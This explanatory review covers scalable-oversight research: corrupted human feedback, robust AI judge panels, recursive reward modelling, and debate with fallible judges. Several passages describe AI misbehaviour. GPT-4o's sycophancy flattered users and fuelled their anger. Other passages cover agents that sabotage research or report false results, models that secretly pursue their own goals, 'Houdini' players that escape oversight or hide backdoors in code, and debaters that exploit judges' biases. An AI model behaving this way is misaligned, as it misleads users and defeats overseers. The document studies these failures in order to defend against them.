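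The first term depends on a lemma that the median and mean of the raters' true weights converge as the group grows. The lemma is correct if the weights are distributed symmetrically around their mean, but not for every distribution it is supposed to cover. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −4. In a large group, the median is 1 and the mean is −1, and adding more raters doesn't close the gap. The algorithm would then keep overruling a minority with strong preferences, such as the low-income students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant.

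All these results are theoretical. The general lesson about medians seems sound, but the algorithm is far from ready for a company to use on a chatbot.

### Learning from partly altered comparisons

A saboteur doesn't care whether lying pays, so the developer needs a method that still works when some of the data is false. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that an attacker sees the whole dataset and then changes up to a fraction *ε* of the comparisons in any way. Their method fits the reward model as follows:

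1. Fit the rewards to the comparisons.
2. Set aside the fraction *ε* of comparisons that the fitted rewards make least probable.
3. Fit the rewards again to the rest, and repeat until the fit stops improving.

A vote for an answer that scores 5 points lower than its rival stands out, because the fitted model gives it a probability of less than 1%. But a false vote on a nearly even pair is hard to tell from an honest one. If the gap is 0.2 points, the model predicts that 45% of votes will go to the lower-scoring answer. The filter therefore misses most false votes on close pairs, although each of them changes the rewards less. It may also remove honest votes from people with unusual preferences.

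The developer must supply a value for *ε*. The harm that remains depends on how well the data cover the behaviour the model could learn. If coverage is good in every direction, Mandal and colleagues prove an upper limit on the harm that shrinks almost in proportion to *ε*. Under weaker assumptions, the limit shrinks with the square root or fourth root of *ε*, so cutting *ε*, the altered share, from 4% to 1% would lower it by half or by about 30%, respectively.

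*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) keeps every comparison but limits its influence. It adds an adjustable number to each comparison that can account for a surprising vote, and a penalty discourages the algorithm from using it too often. In ordinary training, a vote for an answer that scores 3 points lower than the alternative pulls on the rewards with a strength of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a vote between answers with equal scores. A penalty of 0.1 reduces both strengths to 0.1.

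The learned rewards can provably be as accurate as with clean data, provided the number of altered comparisons grows more slowly than the dataset. A fixed group of saboteurs who each judge a limited number of pairs would meet this condition. The condition fails if 1% of all raters are saboteurs, because hiring more raters then brings in proportionally more saboteurs.

The researchers tested the method on simulated robots with simulated preference labels. The table gives each robot's performance as a percentage of what it achieved when trained on the true reward.

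| Share of labels altered | Cheetah, ordinary training | Cheetah, robust training | Ant, ordinary training | Ant, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 94% | 90% | 88% | 92% |
| 12.5% | 84% | 87% | 75% | 82% |
| 25% | 9% | 21% | 21% | 26% |

Robust training helped in most cases, but neither method worked well when a quarter of the labels were false. Results also varied widely between runs at that level, so the last row is weak evidence that the robust method was better.

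Bukharin and colleagues also applied the method to two public sets of human preferences without adding any false labels. It flagged 1.2% of comparisons between chatbot replies and 10.8% of comparisons between summaries. An AI judge preferred the resulting chatbot's replies to those of the starting model 64.1% of the time, up from 59.9% with ordinary DPO. For summaries, the figure was 62.1%, up from 57.7%. These gains suggest that the flagged labels were unhelpful, but not that anyone gave them maliciously. Some may have been mistakes, and others honest preferences that few people share.

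### When most raters are dishonest

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) explains why no method that relies on raters' scores alone can guarantee good results when most raters may be dishonest. Dishonest raters could copy the honest raters' pattern of scores but shuffle which item gets which score. The two groups would then look equally consistent, and nothing in the data would show which to believe.

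A few trusted judgements are enough to break the tie. In the researchers' set-up, many people rate items, such as essays, and a manager wants to find the best ones. Some fraction of the raters are reliable, and the rest may lie, work together and know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The main idea has three steps:

1. Group raters who agree about which items are best. Reliable raters should end up in one large group.
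2. List all groups that are at least as large as the reliable group should be. If 20% of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size.
3. Have the manager rate a few randomly chosen items, and trust the group that agrees with the manager most.

Grouping raters is difficult because each person rates only a few items, so two raters usually have none in common. The algorithm therefore estimates the missing ratings, assuming that raters follow a small number of patterns. It also assumes that each rater gives top marks to the same share of items. Otherwise, someone who gave top marks to half of all items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to only 10%.

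Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, with 99% probability, the chosen items are on average almost as good as the true best ones. The manager's work does not grow with the number of raters or items, and neither does each rater's, as long as the two numbers grow together. However, the number of ratings per person that they prove sufficient increases eightfold when the fraction of reliable raters halves, and sixteenfold when the permitted error halves. Halving the permitted error also roughly quadruples the manager's work.

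The difficult part for scalable oversight is finding a manager who can judge the items at all. The proof also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and broadly agree with the manager about which items are better. The guarantee concerns average quality, so a saboteur may get one dangerous item accepted even when the guarantee holds.

### Robust panels of AI judges

AI judges can unintentionally fail in ways that resemble sabotage. A judge might give everything top marks, or produce output so garbled that the software records a score of zero. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, ICML 2026) studies panels of AI judges that each score an answer on several qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. Developers usually average the scores, so one bad judge can shift the mean as much as one dishonest rater could.

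The researchers replace the average with the geometric median, which is the set of scores with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. This is the ordinary median when judges score only one quality, but when they score several, it can also take account of unusual combinations. Suppose most judges give an answer about 2.5 out of 5 for both helpfulness and correctness, and one judge gives it 0 for helpfulness and 5 for correctness. The geometric median treats that judge's scores as one distant point, while taking a separate median for each quality ignores the combination.

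The tests used 13 openly available models and three public datasets. On HelpSteer2, the researchers corrupted 30% of the individual judges' scores. A panel of three small models had a typical error of 1.18 when its scores were combined with the geometric median, and about 1.45 with the average. The largest single model, with about 18 times as many parameters as the whole panel, had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. Without corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the average's, and usually about 1% higher.

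In another test, with 40% of scores corrupted, the average's error was about 540 times as large as the geometric median's. That result is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare in practice, because the corrupted scores could fall far outside the scale, and a developer could reject those. Even the geometric median's error of 9.2 was larger than any possible error on HelpSteer2's scale of 0 to 4.

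A panel of three can tolerate only one bad judge. If each score has an independent 30% chance of corruption, two or more judges fail on about 22% of items. Real judges also tend to fail together, which makes multiple failures on the same item more likely at the same overall failure rate. Acharya and colleagues found average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between their judges' scores. They list tests on naturally occurring failures as the most important next step.

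### Users who reward what pleases them

The physiotherapist does not lie, but enough people like him can teach a model to flatter its users. Something like this happened to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in an update that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

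User ratings contributed in two ways. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, partly because of the positive user feedback, and later called this the wrong decision.

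To see how adding a reward can have this effect, suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main reward and 2 points higher on user ratings. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points. The developer's choice of weight changes which answer wins, even though users' preferences stay the same.

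OpenAI described this explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and the company said each change may have contributed. OpenAI did not report a test in which only the user ratings were removed, so how much they contributed is unknown. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

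The remedies for lying would not have prevented this. Strategyproof methods encourage people to report their preferences honestly, which these users were already doing. If most users enjoy flattery, the median user does too, and a method that removes unusual votes may remove those of people who dislike flattery. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes weighting each user's votes by their reliability, which it estimates using the known difference in quality between two models. That might reduce the influence of careless or hostile users, but someone who likes flattery may still usually prefer the better model and so be judged reliable.

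OpenAI's own remedies mostly added other evidence to user ratings. It said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even if users liked the model. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which could help where flattery becomes annoying or its bad effects become obvious. It would help less with the physiotherapist, who might take ibuprofen with his warfarin for months, feel fine and remain satisfied with the advice.

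## Recursive reward modelling and the build-up of error

In ordinary RLHF, a rater's mistake affects the model they are helping to train. In recursive reward modelling, that model then helps other people judge a more capable one, so the mistake can mislead them too. Leike and colleagues asked whether developers could make the process correct itself, for example by training assistants to look for such mistakes, but left the question open.

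### One task through two levels of assistance

Suppose a developer wants an AI system to write papers that review the evidence on new drugs. One paper asks whether people on warfarin can safely take a new painkiller, and it relies on 40 claims about published studies. Few raters could check all this alone, so the developer trains two assistants before training the system that writes the papers:

1. Raters train a checker, which compares one claim with the study it cites and reports whether the study supports it.
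2. Raters train a reviewer, which assesses a whole paper. They judge its assessments with the help of the checker's 40 reports.
3. Raters train the author system by choosing between papers, with the help of the reviewer's assessments.

Mistakes can enter through the labels that train the checker. One of the 40 studies is a trial that found no clear rise in bleeding but was too small to rule one out, and the paper cites it as proof of safety. If the checker's raters don't understand that failing to find a clear rise is different from showing there is none, they will prefer reports that accept such claims, and the checker will accept them in every paper it checks. Occasional misclicks would do much less harm, because they mostly average out in training.

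Raters can also misuse the checker's advice. Suppose the checker correctly reports that claim 17 misquotes its source. A rater who earns a fixed sum per task may skim the 40 reports and choose an assessment that omits the misquotation. If many raters do the same, the reviewer learns to ignore such problems. A careful rater can also err by trusting a mistaken report.

Finally, raters can give the wrong verdict on the paper even when the reviewer's assessment is accurate. They may pick the paper whose conclusion they prefer or, like the nurse in the ibuprofen example, vote against their own judgement. This distorts the author system's training but does not make the checker or the reviewer worse.

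Better pay might stop the skimming, but it would not fix a checker already trained by people who misunderstood the statistics. All 40 claims could also be accurate in a paper that leaves out every unfavourable study. Leike and colleagues suggest having one assistant propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions, though people would have to train those assistants too.

### The arithmetic of 40 sub-judgements

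If the checker is wrong about 2% of claims and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 40 reports is

$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 55\%$$

Voting helps a great deal if the checkers' errors are also independent of one another. A majority of three checkers is wrong 0.12% of the time, and the chance of at least one error in 40 falls to about 5%. If all three make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 55%. The table includes a case in between, where a quarter of each checker's errors are on claims that mislead every checker.

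| Errors | One checker | Three checkers | Nine checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 55% | 5% | less than 0.01% |
| A quarter shared | 55% | 20% | 18% |
| All shared | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Three copies of one checker learned from the same raters, so they will share most of those raters' misconceptions.

The effect of one wrong report depends on how the reviewer combines the reports. If the reviewer rejects a paper whenever the checker objects to any claim, a single false alarm is enough to reject a sound paper, and 55% of sound papers are rejected this way. A paper with one false claim is accepted only if the checker misses that claim and raises no false alarm about the other 39, which happens less than 1% of the time. This rule suits a developer who worries more about accepting an unsafe paper than about rejecting a sound one. If the reviewer instead scores a paper by the share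 of claims that pass, one wrong report changes the score by 2.5 percentage points, which matters only when two papers have close scores.

These figures assume that false claims are no harder to catch than others. Training an author system to win approval makes this assumption less likely to hold, because the system will tend to make the kinds of false claim that the checker misses.

Errors also build up across levels unless supervisors catch enough of them. Suppose each result depends on ten results from the level below, any one of which can spoil it, and each level adds its own 2% chance of error. If supervisors catch a share *c* of the errors from below, the error rate at level *k* is

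$$e_k = 1 - 0.98\,\bigl(1 - (1-c)\,e_{k-1}\bigr)^{10}$$

| Errors from below that supervisors catch | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| 90% | 2% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 2% | 6% | 13% | 25% |

If supervisors catch 95% of an assistant's errors, the error rate levels off at about 4%, but if they catch only 80%, it roughly doubles with each level of recursion. A supervisor who shares a misconception with the people who trained the assistant will catch none of the errors that misconception causes.

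### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original papers on RLHF and debate, proposed using redundancy to remove errors faster than new levels add them. He called this reliability amplification. After each round that combines many assistants into a more capable system, there would be another step to make the system more reliable:

1. Run three copies of the system, let them discuss the problem, and have each propose an action.
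2. Have each copy vote for every proposal it approves of.
3. Choose at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If two sound copies can always outvote a faulty one, the group fails only when at least two copies fail. For a small failure rate *ε*, the chance of that is about 3*ε*².

Whether voting can offset the build-up of error depends on the starting failure rate. Suppose a system combines ten assistants and fails whenever any of them fails. If each assistant fails 0.1% of the time, the combined system fails 1% of the time, and voting cuts this to 0.03%, making the system more reliable than each assistant. If each fails 1% of the time, the combined rate is 9.6%, voting cuts it only to 2.6%, and after another round of combining and voting it reaches 13%. In this example, the starting rate must be below about 0.35% to keep error from growing.

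The proposal also has several premises:

- The copies fail independently.
- Sound copies can recognise good proposals, or each other, better than chance.
- They can agree on one answer when many are acceptable. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy with a good answer votes only for its own, voting cannot single out the bad answer.
- A faulty copy is not much more capable than the others, or it might persuade them or find harms they cannot foresee.

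In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives the example of a failure in which a person, on one day in a million, feels an urge to watch the world burn. A large group is very unlikely to contain two people with this urge on the same day. Christiano treats failures caused by particular situations as a separate problem.

The checker's misunderstanding of small trials is a failure of that separate kind. If each copy makes the mistake on 90% of such claims, a majority of three makes it on 97%. Reliability amplification could therefore remove random mistakes, but it would reinforce the mistakes that the raters taught all the copies.

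In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, Richard Möhn ran a very small test of how an overseer's failures affect a model that learns from it. He reports that the model became more reliable than its overseer, as one would expect if the failures were random enough to average out. He also says that the experiment yielded few insights and that his own mistakes made some of the other results useless.

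### Splitting questions among people

Recursive reward modelling also needs tasks that people can divide into manageable parts. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into pieces that each make sense alone. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested a version of this with claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert:

1. An expert read a review and wrote either a true or a false claim about it, with at least 90% confidence in which it was.
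2. The expert built an argument for the claim from subclaims and quotations, and another expert added quotations that undermined it.
3. Judges who had not seen the review each assessed single steps, such as whether the quotations supported a subclaim.
4. The method accepted the claim only if the judges' combined assessment of every step was favourable.

The final analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements. Without any evidence, judges could not tell true claims from false ones. With the full arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. It wrongly rejected 14 true claims, as one would expect from a rule that can reject an argument because of a single weak step.

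The 69% is probably too optimistic, because Ought chose the rule for combining judges' answers after seeing the results. The rule kept false acceptances low by letting the most sceptical judge of each step decide. Two other rules, which used less extreme judgements, were right 59% and 55% of the time. The choice of rule mattered a lot because judges disagreed widely about the same step. The experiment also could not show whether arguments with subclaims worked better than quotations alone.

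Ought's examples of wrongly accepted claims show how splitting a task can create shared errors. One false claim, about a film review, was that the film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats". Details scattered through the review, such as one character's college degree, suggested they were adults, but no short quotation made this clear. Every judge of that step lacked the same context, so adding judges would not have helped much. In most of the wrongly accepted arguments, judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing.

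Errors can also survive when people see all the earlier work. In a 2018 experiment, 103 volunteer programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematical programming problems, passing their notes and code to the next person. They started 40 problems and solved four, although many problems attracted few participants. In the longest chain, a one-line bug was still there when the 41st person finished. Ten minutes gave each person little time to both understand the program and check it for mistakes.

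### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test of recursive reward modelling with human raters, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise short passages of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Raters compared summaries at each level without reading the book. Collecting the same feedback from people who had read the book would have cost over 50 times as much per judgement.

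Raters judged each summary only against the text the model had received, so a higher-level summary could get full marks even if it repeated a passage summary's confusion of two characters. To measure the final result, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 new books and score the summaries from 1 to 7. Scores for whole books were significantly lower than for any of the separate tasks, which the researchers attribute to errors accumulating at each level. On average, the best model's summaries were much worse than those written by people, and just over 5% of the model's summaries scored 6.

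The fall in scores probably overstates the build-up of error, because people who have read a book can notice omissions that the other raters could not. But more training on passages generally improved the summaries one level up, which suggests that the quality of lower-level summaries does affect the summaries built from them. Training on all levels worked about as well as training on only the first group of passages and their combined summary, and the last large model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before.

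Other experiments have tested whether judging gets easier at higher levels. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 32 graduates answer exam questions, critique pairs of answers, critique pairs of critiques, and in some tests go one level further. Participants gave their own answer to the question at every level.

| Task, with 64 questions each where people's work was judged | Answering alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
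|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, work by people | 49% | 58% | 61% | 67% |
| Mathematics, work by people | 66% | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| Harder English, work by a small AI model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| Harder mathematics, work by a small AI model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Harder mathematics, work by a larger AI model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |

When people judged other people's work, accuracy rose at every level and was higher than that of a majority vote among seven separate answers, which took about as much effort. When they judged AI critiques, accuracy fell slightly at the last level. On the harder English questions, people at that level did slightly worse than the AI critiques they were judging. The differences between the last two levels are small, so they are weak evidence of either progress or decline. All the participants had similar abilities, and the study did not train a new model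 on their verdicts.

No experiment has tested full recursive reward modelling with varied supervisors. In such a test, researchers would train assistants on labels from people who differ in competence, effort, honesty and motive, have other people use those assistants to train a more capable system, and trace whose mistakes carried through to that system.

### Contested sub-tasks and correlated evidence

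Even careful experts may disagree about the pieces of a divided task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which four AISI researchers published in May 2026, considers the task of estimating whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. One sub-task is to decide how much an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model bears on that question. Someone still has to make this judgement, and a mistake could invalidate any conclusion that depends on it. The researchers accept that splitting the task helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they say nobody knows how often that is true in this kind of research.

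Voting on contested pieces can even produce a conclusion that most supervisors reject. Suppose the painkiller is safe only if a trial was both long enough and relevant to older patients. Three raters disagree:

| | Long enough? | Relevant? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the developer combines the votes on the two sub-questions, the answer is that the painkiller is safe, although two of the three raters think the evidence does not show this.

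The AISI researchers also argue that correct pieces can add up to a wrong conclusion. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is safe. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on one theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. A supervisor who treated the papers as independent would be far too confident, even if each paper's stated uncertainty were correct.

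Such links can come from AI researchers that share training data, human reviewers with the same biases, or methods that a whole field uses. They can be hard to find, because a group of papers may be linked even when no two of them are. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the links, but the supervisor would then have to trust whoever chose the papers. The researchers argue that existing scalable oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine such evidence. They support this with reasoning and examples, not an experiment. Their conclusion is strongest for safety assessments, where waiting for a mistake to become obvious could be catastrophic. In the painkiller example, by contrast, later trials might correct the error.

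### Longer chains and wider gaps in ability

Adding levels makes each gap in ability smaller but creates more places to fail. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this trade-off with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They had AI models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or detect a "Houdini" that is trying to escape oversight. If the Guard's rating in a game is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

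$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

In a chain, each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. The whole chain succeeds only if every step does, so the researchers multiply the steps' probabilities of success.

Suppose the game favours the Guard by 400 points when both players are equally capable, and the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. Oversight in one step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. The overall success rate falls to 56% with three steps and 52% with four, so two is best. If the game favours neither side, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%, so adding an intermediate overseer lowers the chance of success.

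Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to their four games, using the best number of steps for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

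The success rate for debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing, whereas guessing almost never succeeds in the other games. Success rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

These are projections from simplified games. The researchers simulated only single steps and assumed the steps were independent, but a mistake at one step could make later mistakes more or less likely. They also measured general ability with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbot answers, so their scale may partly reflect what voters like.

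All the Guards were AI models, but in recursive reward modelling the first overseer is a person, and people vary in ability. In the two-step example, a first overseer who is 200 points weaker than the developer assumed would succeed 50% of the time instead of 76%. The chain's chance of success would fall from 58% to 38%, even if the next overseer were as good as planned.

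## Debate in theory when the judge is systematically wrong

In recursive reward modelling, a supervisor's mistakes do harm wherever they occur, but in debate, a debater has a reason to seek them out, because it can win by steering the argument towards questions the judge gets wrong. The original complexity proof for debate avoided this problem by using an error-free algorithm as the judge. Later theory assumes a fallible human judge and examines which conclusions a developer can still trust.

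### The human oracle

Theorists often model the judge as an oracle, which answers questions without any account of how it reaches the answers. One version treats the oracle as a function

$$H: X \to \Delta(Y)$$

where *X* is the set of questions, *Y* is the set of answers, and Δ(*Y*) is the set of probability distributions over those answers. Each query draws one answer from the distribution for that question. If a developer puts every question to a randomly chosen supervisor, the distribution describes the whole pool. When four raters in five think that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, *H* returns that answer 80% of the time.

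A large computation *M* consults *H*. For example, *M* might be the complete argument about whether a drug is safe, including every objection and reply, with people answering the simple questions at the ends of its branches. *M* is too large to run in full, so the debaters choose one path through it. Irving describes debate as a faster way of evaluating such a computation, and splits its safety into two questions. The first is whether the full computation would give safe results, even with small disturbances, and the second is whether training two debaters leads to those results. If people are systematically biased, the full computation can be unsafe however well the debate works.

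*M* can remove random error by repeating a question and taking the majority answer, as with votes from many raters. If most answers to the question are wrong, repetition makes the wrong result more likely. *M* can avoid a systematic error only by reaching its conclusion through other questions that people answer correctly.

### Where human error enters the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving sketched one for debate in 2025. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The case rests on four claims:

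- Training has made the agent good at debate.
- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- The agent stays about as honest after the company starts using it.
- The company can tolerate the errors that remain.

Systematic human error threatens the second claim. If judges reliably prefer a certain kind of false answer, an agent that is good at debate will give it. *Can we trust the judge* recounts a partial safeguard suggested in the sketch. Developers would hold one debater fixed and train the other to find flaws in its answers that a human judge might miss. This helps only if the judge recognises a flaw once the debater points it out. Irving worries in particular about AI systems that do safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

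### Letting the critic overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a way to allow for such errors without knowing where they are. He assumes that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions drawn from some distribution *μ*. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob also has the power to overrule the human:

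1. Bob chooses a set of questions, *R*.
2. A question drawn from *μ* may fall in *R* with probability at most *ε*.
3. Whenever the debate puts a question from *R* to the human, Bob may replace the answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives every set of replacements Bob could make. If her claim is false, Bob can replace people's wrong answers with the right ones. The debate then goes as it would with a judge who made no errors, and Alice loses.

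Bob may also be the dishonest debater, in which case he will replace right answers with wrong ones. A true claim must then hold up despite both his replacements and the human's own errors, which in the worst case together produce wrong answers on a fraction 2*ε* of questions.

Suppose *μ* covers 100 equally likely questions. Alice truthfully claims that a new painkiller is dangerous with warfarin. A laboratory experiment shows that the painkiller slows the breakdown of warfarin, and hospital records show that patients who took both drugs bled more. Either piece of evidence would be enough, and the human judges both correctly. If *ε* is 1%, Bob can overrule one answer, but the other piece of evidence still supports the claim. If both depend on the same disputed blood test, however, he can defeat them together by overruling the answer about that test.

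Now suppose Alice falsely claims the painkiller is safe, citing a small trial that found no clear rise in bleeding. The human wrongly accepts that the trial rules out a rise, so Bob overrules that answer and wins. If Alice has a second argument that exploits a different misconception, overruling one answer is not enough. The human is then wrong on at least 2% of questions, which violates the assumption behind Bob's 1% limit.

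| Alice's argument | Bob may overrule 1% of questions | Bob may overrule 2% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| True claim, two separate lines | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| True claim, both lines depend on one question | Bob wins | Bob wins |
| False claim, one line that fools the human | Bob wins | Bob wins |
| False claim, two separate lines that fool the human | Alice wins | Bob wins |

Raising *ε* defeats more false claims but also more true ones. Alice needs more separate lines of argument than Bob can break within his limit. Adding steps to a single line does not help her, because Bob needs to break only one step.

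In practice, Bob could not write down *R*, which has to cover every question that might come up. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever the debate calls for the human's answer, software asks Cliff whether to overrule it, then resets Cliff to the saved state. The developer first tests Cliff on questions drawn from *μ*. With an *ε* of 1%, Cliff should overrule no more than about 10 in 1,000. But Cliff must anticipate at the start which answers will matter later. Irving had not worked out how to let Bob decide as the debate goes on, since different branches of an argument can use the same questions.

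### Which distribution of questions

The judge's error rate depends on *μ*, the distribution of questions over which it is measured. *μ* could be the natural distribution, meaning the questions that people normally receive, or the distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge. The two could be very different, because debaters can concentrate on strange questions that almost never arise in ordinary life. Irving therefore warns that a low error rate on natural questions does not make debate safe.

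Suppose people are wrong on 1% of natural questions, and debaters learn to steer half of all debates to questions in that 1%. The judge is then wrong in at least half of the debates, although the judge would score 99% on a survey of natural questions.

The same choice determines how much Bob can overrule. If his limit is 1% of the questions that debaters ask, he can correct at most a fiftieth of the judge's errors, and most of the false claims that depend on those errors will win. If his limit is 1% of natural questions, he can correct all the errors. But he can also overrule every answer in that half of the debates when Alice is right, so many true claims will lose.

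The developer can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but may not know the natural distribution. Observing the questions does not show how often people answer them correctly, so the limit on errors remains an assumption either way. If the debaters keep training, their questions may also change after the developer has measured the error rate.

### Can anyone measure the error rate?

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could verify *ε* when many of the relevant questions have no trusted answers to compare with. Irving suggested two approaches. The first is to put more effort into a sample of questions, for example by giving a team of experts much more time, and see how often the ordinary judge disagrees with them. This requires knowing *μ*, which he concedes is hard. It also misses any error the experts share with the judge.

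The second is to raise *ε* until debate stops being useful for the work at hand, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving says this "isn't amazing" but expects developers to set several safety parameters this way. This would give the largest allowance for human error that still leaves debate useful, but it would not show that people's errors stay within that allowance.

Wei Dai also doubted that any hard claim could survive Bob's objections. His analogy replaces the human with an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. Suppose Alice claims that a particular program stops but cannot prove it. Only a tiny fraction of all questions about programs bear on this program, so Bob can overrule the answers to all those questions and stay within his limit.

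The same problem could arise with ordinary questions. If *μ* covers a million equally likely questions and *ε* is 1%, Bob can overrule 10,000 of them, which is probably enough to cover every question relevant to one new painkiller. The objection assumes that Bob chooses *R* after seeing the claim, as he does in the version with Cliff. In principle he could choose it earlier, because the human's errors do not depend on which claim Alice makes. A dishonest Bob could then no longer aim all his replacements at one claim, but an honest Bob would have to know the human's errors on every subject in advance.

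So the current rule may reject almost every claim that is both true and hard to establish. Irving has said that part of his aim is to recognise when people cannot judge a question reliably, so that developers can still use debate on other questions. A rejection is useful for that purpose, although the developer could not tell from it whether the claim was false or merely hard to defend.

### Judge hacking and the case for juries

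Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's weaknesses rather than by being right. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) is a theoretical paper on the problem. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), it shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and proposes juries of varied judges as a possible defence.

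On this view, the worst claim a debater can steer towards is what matters, not the judge's average accuracy. Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey made a related point in 2019, when they proposed measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. An answer that few debaters would find by chance still matters if training will lead them to it.

A calculation shows how a jury could help. Suppose each judge is wrong about 10% of claims, and a dishonest debater can choose which of several claims to end the debate on. The debater wins if most of the jury is wrong about any one of those claims.

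| Jury | Liar wins with 10 claims to choose from | Liar wins with 100 claims to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 65% | over 99.9% |
| Three judges with independent errors | 25% | 94% |
| Nine judges with independent errors | 1% | 9% |
| Nine judges with the same errors | 65% | over 99.9% |

Nine independent judges would be right about more than 99.9% of randomly chosen claims, but the liar beats them 9% of the time by choosing the best of 100 claims, and 59% of the time by choosing from 1,000. Average accuracy therefore greatly understates how reliable a jury needs to be, and the jurors must not share weaknesses. Voudouris, Witte and Akata also predict that larger juries will not help when judges share a bias.

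Carro and colleagues list four questions about jury design that the theory leaves open:

- whether judges' stated confidence is accurate enough to use as a weight on their votes
- what kind of diversity makes their errors differ
- whether judges should discuss a case before voting, since discussion can spread errors as well as correct them
- whether juries should combine people with AI systems

There is some direct evidence that a debater could exploit people's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case. They did this equally often for the side accusing the real culprit and the side accusing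 an innocent suspect. Rewriting a side's speeches moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

No single technique had a statistically significant effect, so the study does not show which weakness matters most. The researchers also kept only the rewritten debates that shifted at least one AI model's verdict and shifted none in the opposite direction. This selection makes 8.6 points a poor estimate of the effect of careless rhetoric, but it resembles training, where a debater would also keep whatever worked.

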